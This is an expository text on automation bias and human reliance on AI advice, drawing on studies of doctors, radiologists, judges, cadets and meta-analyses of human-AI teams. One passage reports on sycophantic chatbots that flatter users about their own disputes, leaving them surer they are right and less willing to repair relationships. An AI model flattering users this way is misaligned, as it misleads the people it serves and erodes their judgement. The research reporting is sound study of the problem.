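Suppose the doctor first puts the man's risk at 30 per cent, the system calculates 70 per cent, and she settles on 50 per cent. Her weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. At the hospital with a threshold of 50 per cent, moving halfway is enough to change her decision from sending him home to admitting him.

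The measure does not show whether 0.5 was a sensible weight. Let D be the doctor's average squared error and S the system's. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the most accurate combined estimate is

best weight = D / (D + S).

If she and the system are equally accurate, the best weight to give its advice is 0.5. If the system's errors are typically half the size of hers, D is four times S, so the best weight is 0.8 and she should have said 62 per cent. Moving a long way towards the advice is therefore not necessarily a sign of bias, and moving only halfway may be too little.

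### Options, order and defaults

The list of options can affect a choice even if it contains no numbers. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) asked family doctors about a patient with osteoarthritis. The doctors could refer the patient to a specialist with or without trying a new drug first. Those offered two drugs were 19 percentage points less likely to prescribe any drug than those offered only one. They could still have prescribed the drug the other group was offered, so the difficulty of choosing between two similar drugs probably led some to avoid the choice. A system that adds a second reasonable antibiotic to its list could likewise change whether a doctor prescribes one at all.

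Order mainly affects what people look at. The travel company Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, and Ursu (2018) analysed the results in *The Power of Rankings*. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once a customer had opened a hotel's page, its position made no difference to whether she booked. Experts respond to order too. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an order unrelated to their quality. The paper at the top got about 30 per cent more views and citations. If recruiters behave the same way, a ranking of two hundred applicants mainly harms good candidates near the bottom, because nobody opens their files.

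A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options in Advance Directives*, gave seriously ill patients a form for stating their goals for care at the end of life. Comfort was chosen over prolonging life by 77 per cent of patients when the form had comfort already selected, 61 per cent when nothing was selected, and 43 per cent when life extension was selected. The default made this difference even though the choice was important and patients could change the answer by ticking another box. Many of them probably had no firm preference beforehand, or took the default as a hint about what doctors recommend.

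Accepting a default also saves effort. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A hospital creates the same incentive if its software fills in "admit" and asks for a written reason only when the doctor chooses something else. The effort people are willing to make also depends on the stakes. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to accept a bad suggestion when writing an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

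### Numbers and their apparent precision

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

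Unlike a wheel of fortune, a risk score contains information, so the doctor has good reason to move her estimate towards it. But the experiment shows that people also move towards numbers that contain none. If her estimate rises from 30 to 50 per cent after she sees a score of 70, she cannot easily tell how much of the change is due to evidence and how much to anchoring. Her estimate would probably also have risen if a programming error had produced the 70.

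A precise number can have a stronger effect than a round one. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, found that people adjusted a starting price less when it was precise than when it was round. However, *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that very precise opening prices worked on amateurs but backfired with experts, who doubted the competence of whoever had named them. These experiments were about prices, so they are only indirect evidence about medical scores. Still, "35%" may look more reliable to a doctor than "about a third", even if the model's estimates are not precise enough to separate 35% from 30%.

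### Explanations that persuade

Designers add explanations partly so that people can spot bad advice. In an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: similar examples and the features that most influenced the AI's answer. Both findings can be true, because people who accept more right advice and more wrong advice may be no better at telling the two apart.

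In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them could revise their answers after seeing an AI's classification, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced that classification. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, each person gave up about one right answer because of the AI and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones.

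In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants who found the AI more transparent followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. They also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were linked to following more wrong advice. Among participants who trusted the AI and held it responsible to similar degrees, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice, but this difference was too small to offset the links through trust and responsibility.

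The study shows that feeling informed and following bad advice can occur together, but not that the explanations caused the bad decisions. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but not how transparent people found the AI, which they measured with a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had followed the AI twelve times might afterwards make sense of her choices by saying that she understood and trusted it. The explanations correlated only weakly with following wrong advice, at about 0.1, which could easily be chance in a group of 200.

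People can also rely on an AI's explanation instead of checking its sources. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Each could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. People who also saw a written explanation used the documents less often, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants in every group named the documents as their most useful source. The documents were unusually easy to open, however. In earlier research cited in the paper, where the sources were links to other websites, people opened one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

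Fluent text can also change what a person wants to say. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot that favoured one side of an issue. The participants' texts and opinions both moved towards that side.

### Sharing the blame

A person who follows official advice can point to it if things go wrong. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in fictional malpractice cases. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, respondents judged a doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. The experiment did not test whether doctors act on this, but such judgements give a doctor worried about liability a reason to follow a recommendation she doubts.

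Holding people accountable for their results can reduce the errors they make with an automated aid. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flight task. These students made fewer errors with the aid than students who were not accountable for either. Thomas Dratsch, who led an experiment on mammograms, also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the experiment.

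### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as ordering a biopsy because software marked harmless tissue as suspicious. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, such as overlooking a tumour the software did not mark.

In the mammogram experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram was a category that supposedly came from an AI. This suggestion was always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

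| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed how much experience mattered. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to choose the right category, but they still chose the wrong one more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

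The experiment probably exaggerates the harm a good system would do. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without an AI. After the warm-up, three in ten suggestions were wrong, which would be a poor record for a real product. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answer, and choosing the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table does not show how they would have rated the same 12 without one. Some of the fall from about 80 to 20 per cent may come from losing a helpful hint.

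A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included this comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a normal blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3 per cent of the time without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent of the time with it. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers. There were apparently only three readers in each group, so one unusually confident expert could have changed the result considerably. Still, the result supports the pattern in the mammogram experiment and shows that wrong advice can make inexperienced readers less accurate than they would be alone.

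When an AI fails to mark something, people can miss it because they do not look at it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to mark some cancers. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They were also less likely to look at the cancers, and looked at them for less time. A reader who has not looked at a tumour has no evidence of her own for disagreeing with the AI, so reminding her to think critically about its output may not help much.

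### Cadets, the public and advice about aircraft

A 2026 study of military cadets found less automation bias than many people feared. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw an opinion attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

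In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures understate over-reliance because they include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed it, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

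The researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, but the comparison cannot establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots make mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a few practice rounds may not measure how much more confident the cadets were in their answers.

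The experiment also tested the effect of a claim to authority. Some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others read that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds after reading the first description and 4.6 per cent after reading the second. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response was reasonable because the description was their only information about the adviser's quality, but a vendor's reassurance could have had the same effect. Neither group treated AI advice very differently from human advice.

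Kahn and colleagues counted 44.4 per cent of cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice, but these similar figures may not mean that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. The percentages are out of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so taken literally they would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even those who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

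### Wrong advice from language models

Researchers have begun similar trials with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult sound ChatGPT recommendations on every case. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The doctors did not have to use the advice.

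In one trial, doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent. If the wrong advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it appeared, it lowered them by about 23 points per case. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show how much worse the doctors given wrong advice did than they would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this trial among others and concludes that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or weakly designed ones.

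*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the models' answers were biased. Inexperienced doctors therefore have the most to gain from good advice, though the mammogram and aneurysm studies suggest that they are also the most easily misled.

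Moral advice is harder to test because people disagree about which answers are wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) avoided this problem in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*. ChatGPT had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, and the researchers showed each of 767 Americans one of the two arguments. People's judgements moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About four in five said they would have judged the same way without it, which cannot have been true of all of them. People may therefore underestimate how much such advice affects them.

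A common fault of chatbots is that they side with the user in everyday disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated its answers as better. A person has little reason to look for errors in advice that agrees with what she already thought. The two-step measures of reliance would miss much of this effect, because her answer may stay the same while she becomes more certain of it.

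### When people ignore good advice

Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as following wrong advice. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

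People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose either a statistical model or a person to make forecasts that their pay depended on. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily. A doctor who remembers the one patient a system got badly wrong may similarly overlook the many it got right, especially if nobody records its results.

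But people do not distrust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. These participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier experiments. Even 0.45 may have been too low if the advice was much more accurate than one person's guess.

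Expertise protected radiologists from bad advice, but it can also make people ignore good advice. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's forecasts than laypeople did, and their own forecasts were less accurate as a result. An expert who discounts all advice will avoid an algorithm's mistakes but also miss its corrections to her own. A study therefore has to give experts both good and bad advice to find out whether experience helps them tell the two apart.

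Whether people accept a suggestion also depends on the kind of decision. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from a computer than from a person, partly because they believed a computer would overlook what was unique about them. They objected to being judged as members of a group, so a patient's reluctance counts as algorithm aversion only if the patient wants accuracy more than anything else from medical care.

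Good advice can go unused without anyone rejecting it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But the physicians had to decide what to ask, so some may never have seen the model's best answer. A trial could distinguish this from reluctance to follow the model's advice by showing every physician the same written recommendation.

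A system's track record can also lead people to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. After a long run of right answers, checking seems like wasted effort, so a person is less likely to catch the rare wrong one. When a system raises many false alarms, people become more likely to dismiss its correct ones.

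Only one alarm in five is right at the threshold Stanford chose, so a nurse who has answered four false alarms may well ignore the fifth. Under the rule for choosing a threshold, ignoring it is wrong if missing a deterioration is more than four times as bad as a needless check, which is plausible when a check takes a few minutes. If the check took her away from a sicker patient, ignoring the alarm could be the better decision, but researchers studying reliance would still count it as under-reliance if the alarm turned out to be right.

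## Whether people decide better with recommendations

A hospital installs an alarm to improve patients' outcomes, but how often nurses follow the alarm does not show whether outcomes improve. In their review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the system predicts well, whether it predicts better than the people who now decide, and whether those people decide better when they have it.

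Researchers can check whether a system predicts well by comparing its predictions with what happened. To find out whether it predicts better than people, they need predictions from both for the same cases. To find out whether it helps people decide better, they have to provide its recommendations for some cases and withhold them for others, preferably at random.

### Why better predictions may not mean better decisions

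Suppose a doctor and a system each judge whether to admit the same 100 emergency patients. The doctor is right in 70 cases and the system in 80. They agree in 66 cases and are right in 58 of those. In the 34 cases where they disagree, the system is right in 22 and the doctor in 12. The hospital then shows the doctor the system's recommendations. If she keeps her answer wherever the two agree, the number of cases she gets right depends on how she settles the 34 disagreements.

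| What the doctor does when she and the system disagree | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer every time | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 75, on average |
| Follows the system every time | 80 |
| Picks the right answer every time | 92 |

She does better than the system only if more of her overrides are right than wrong. If she overrides it 14 times and is right 6 times, she gains 6 right decisions and loses 8, so she ends up with 78 right decisions compared with the system's 80. That is better than the 70 she gets right on her own, but her patients would have done better if she had accepted every recommendation.

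A doctor who tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the system's advice also improves, from 70 to 75, even though she cannot tell good advice from bad. So when a study reports that people did better with a system than without it, the result may show only that the system was better than they were and that they sometimes followed it.

### Simulated gains in New York

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outdo judges comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct before trial, mostly missed court dates. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. The extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, instead of being simply the next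 most risky. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of something minor and treating safe people accused of something serious as if they were risky.

In the simulation, the model's choices could cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct. They could reduce racial disparities at the same time. To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, and tried a range of assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

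Ashesh Rambachan's later analysis of the same data suggests a more limited role for the algorithm. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where those mistakes occurred gave better results than the judges alone. Whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one valued the different outcomes.

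These simulations assume that the algorithm's choice takes effect, so they do not show what judges would have done with its advice. Some laboratory studies have tested how members of the public use such advice. In one by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's predictions made better predictions than those who did not, but did significantly worse than the algorithm.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

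*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first in the field to randomise whether judges saw a risk score. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score, for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge could then demand cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court.

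In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts. For cases without a printout, they compared the judge's decision with the recommendation the judge would have seen.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
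| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed it 70 per cent of the time. But according to the counts, 70 per cent is how often the judge agreed with recommendations without seeing them. Seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It made the judge somewhat stricter with people for whom the printout recommended cash bail and somewhat more lenient with the others. These changes almost cancelled out, so a court that looked only at its overall rate of cash bail would have seen no effect.

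To test whether decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misbehaved, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but chance determined which cases came with a printout, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge released more of these people in one group, the judge must have needlessly demanded cash from fewer people in that group.

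The share of arrestees who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4 per cent without the printout and 53.1 per cent with it, which implies 0.7 percentage points fewer needless demands for cash. The share who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Together, these changes amount to about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases, which could easily be chance. For missed court dates and for violent crime, the same calculation gives slightly more errors with the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change for any of the three outcomes.

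The lack of a statistically significant change does not show that there was no change. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the raw counts, without their statistical adjustments, gives a wide range for new crime, from 9 fewer errors per 100 cases to 5 more. That range excludes a very large change in the court's error rate, but it includes improvements that would be worthwhile for a county.

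The trial also cannot show what happens when judges receive advice better than their own judgement, because the score seems to have been worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results the score could have produced if it had decided alone, and found that it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on substantially more people than the judge did. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse. The judge had information the score lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes details of the person's job and family.

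The score's threshold for recommending cash bail may explain part of its poor results. It recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of arrestees, while the judge imposed it on about 25 per cent. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed hearings very harmful. The main comparison of errors gave the same weight to requiring cash bail needlessly and to not requiring it from someone who then committed a crime or missed a hearing. A county that considered a violent crime ten times as bad as needless cash bail might rate the score more favourably, even with the same predictions.

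*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes the trial's results as one judge's track record, and another judge might respond differently. The researchers also counted cash bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if cash bail did not prevent it, so a judge who scored as more accurate would not necessarily have made the court run better. Among people who had to post cash in cases without a printout, 58 of 238 missed court anyway.

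### When judges override

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing to identify low-risk people whom judges could spare from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges there also often departed from the tool's advice. The defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, whereas Black defendants tended to get longer ones. The advice influenced judges less over time.

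Not all of these overrides are errors of prediction. A judge who is lenient with a nineteen-year-old may know that young men reoffend more often and still think he deserves a second chance. Sentencing has aims besides preventing crime, and a tool that predicts reoffending does not measure them. Those aims do not justify harsher treatment of Black defendants, which may reflect judges' bias. In a tentative simulation, Stevenson and Doleac found that following the tool every time would have put fewer people in prison and slightly increased reoffending. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs less imprisonment against more reoffending.

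Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied how well 62 judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations on bail, and found that some of them did better than the algorithm. They then collected details that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances in the case report and whether the defendant was homeless or had an address in another state. Adding these details to a model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions, but worse at predicting those of the unsuccessful judges.

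This suggests that the successful judges used the extra information consistently. They were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misbehaviour. Both groups could see facts that the algorithm lacked, so extra information alone did not ensure good overrides. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers just 62 judges, but it supports Meehl's advice to check each person's record of overrides before trusting their next one.

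Studies that compare courts before and after they adopted a tool show more favourable results. In a 2019 review of 22 such observational studies, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found lower rates of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If half of all defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that share to about 39 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though the first would make a noticeable difference to a county jail. A greater problem is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk score may, for example, also be trying to jail fewer people in other ways, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole reduction to the score.

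Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that AI advice has had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The Dane County figures fit the first conclusion well but support the second less directly, because a judge who rarely changes a decision could still be changing the wrong ones. When the researchers separately examined cases in which the score recommended cash bail and cases in which it did not, they found no clear sign that the judge had learned to override it correctly. The evidence also covers only a few tools, nearly all in American courts.

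### Doctors with and without AI

Medical studies can often test the doctor, the AI and the two together on the same cases. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Severe narrowing is often fatal if untreated, and doctors frequently miss one form in which blood flows through the valve with less pressure than they expect.

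Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with severe narrowing. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's assessment and once without. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. It also flagged 18 of the other 100, and all 18 had moderate narrowing and signs of heart damage. The cardiologists found 79.4 per cent of the severe cases without the AI and 83.8 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI's help, they still missed about one severe case in six, although the AI had flagged all of them.

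Doctors found 66.4 per cent of cases of the form of narrowing they often miss when working alone, and 71.7 per cent with the AI. They disregarded most of the AI's help here, even though this was where they needed it most. But with the AI they read a scan in about four and a half minutes instead of six, and made better decisions about whom to refer for further tests. A hospital might buy the system for those reasons even if it did not improve diagnosis.

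Playford and colleagues also report a significant improvement in accuracy after leaving out one cardiologist who had not benefited. This result deserves little weight, since dropping the participant with the worst result makes almost any system look better. The AI's perfect score may not carry over to ordinary practice. The researchers developed the system themselves, and it applies guideline criteria to the measurements from the scan. Experts had used similar measurements to select the severe cases, so the test probably suited the system. With five cardiologists, it is also hard to tell a general reluctance from the habits of one or two people.

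People can agree with an AI often even when it contributes little to their decisions. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis, including X-rays, heart traces and MRI scans. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81 per cent of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot and was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, the odds that a clinician wrongly kept their first answer were about seven times the odds that they rightly switched to the AI's.

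Trials of language models have given mixed results. In the trial of 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely improved their diagnoses, although the model alone did far better. Sánchez adds that the physicians' result is consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. A second trial asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, a difference that was probably not due to chance. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra time would matter more on a ward than in a trial.

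GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably score higher when working without a doctor. That improvement would not by itself close the gap between a model's performance alone and the performance of doctors who use it.

### Better than the person, or better than either

To see whether these results are typical, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They use "augmentation" to mean that people with AI did better than people alone. "Synergy" is a higher standard, which requires the combination to do better than both people alone and AI alone.

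On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above people alone, but 0.23 below either people or AI alone, whichever was better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people who scored 70 alone would score about 76 with AI, which is about 2 points less than the better of the two would score alone.

The second benchmark is slightly too demanding, because the researchers identified the better performer from the same results. If people and AI are about equally good, whichever scored higher by luck sets the benchmark. The second benchmark may also be unsuitable for a court or hospital that cannot legally or ethically let software decide alone. Such an organisation mainly needs to know whether its staff do better with the system than without it. But if it justifies human review by claiming that people will catch the system's mistakes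 without adding many of their own, it needs the second benchmark.

The average also combines opposite results. In experiments where the AI was better alone, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI, but where people were better alone, it scored 0.46 above them. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same method for several tasks, two of which appear in the first rows of this table. The other rows come from the medical trials.

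| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic cases with GPT-4, median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Severe aortic stenosis, share of cases found | 79.4% | 100% | 83.8% |

People who knew more about birds than the AI did could apparently tell when to trust it. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews could not, and they were less accurate than if they had always followed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. This is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a pattern across experiments and did not test it. If they are right, then as AI improves, more people will be in the position of the hotel review readers, and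 their involvement will make decisions less accurate.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger synthesis, of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier synthesis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The pattern therefore holds for chatbots as well as for older, mostly predictive systems. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had measured the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI can't show whether involving a person made the result better or worse than the AI's own.

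Newer experiments do not clearly support the earlier, encouraging result for people who are better than the AI. In these experiments, AI improved people's performance much more when it was better than they were at the task than when they were better. A doctor who is better than a chatbot at some task may therefore not improve by consulting it.

The two analyses also differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar link with synergy. One possible reason is that explanations make people accept more advice, right or wrong, which raises scores when the AI is usually right. People and AI together did better on both benchmarks when they handled different parts of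 a task.

These links come from comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways. Another weakness of the 2026 analysis is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The close match with the earlier analysis, in which people did this work, makes a large error in the main result less likely.

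### Why people defer in some settings and not in others

In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for only a fifth of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. In Dane County, the recommendations hardly changed the judge's decisions. The difference between laboratory and workplace does not fully explain these results, because people in other experiments also resisted advice. The cardiologists resisted good advice when reading test scans. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, laypeople who saw an algorithm's prediction of reoffending changed their own prediction in only 7 per cent of cases.

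Part of the contrast comes from what researchers measure. In the mammogram experiment, they planted errors and recorded the results in those cases. In court, nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, so researchers report how often the judge agreed or how much agreement rose. A judge could reject a quarter of all recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones.

Judges also often know things that the algorithm does not, whereas a radiologist and an AI look at the same image. This explanation has the best evidence, because Angelova and colleagues collected some of the missing facts and showed that they helped explain the successful judges' decisions. Manchanda and colleagues also found such facts behind unusual rulings in Harris County.

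A judge may also agree with the score about a person's risk but disagree about how much risk justifies cash bail. The Dane County results are consistent with this explanation, because in cases without a printout the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 69 per cent of disagreements. They do not prove it, because the data do not include the judge's own estimate of the risk. Asking judges to write down a probability before they rule would show whether they disagree with the prediction or with the threshold.

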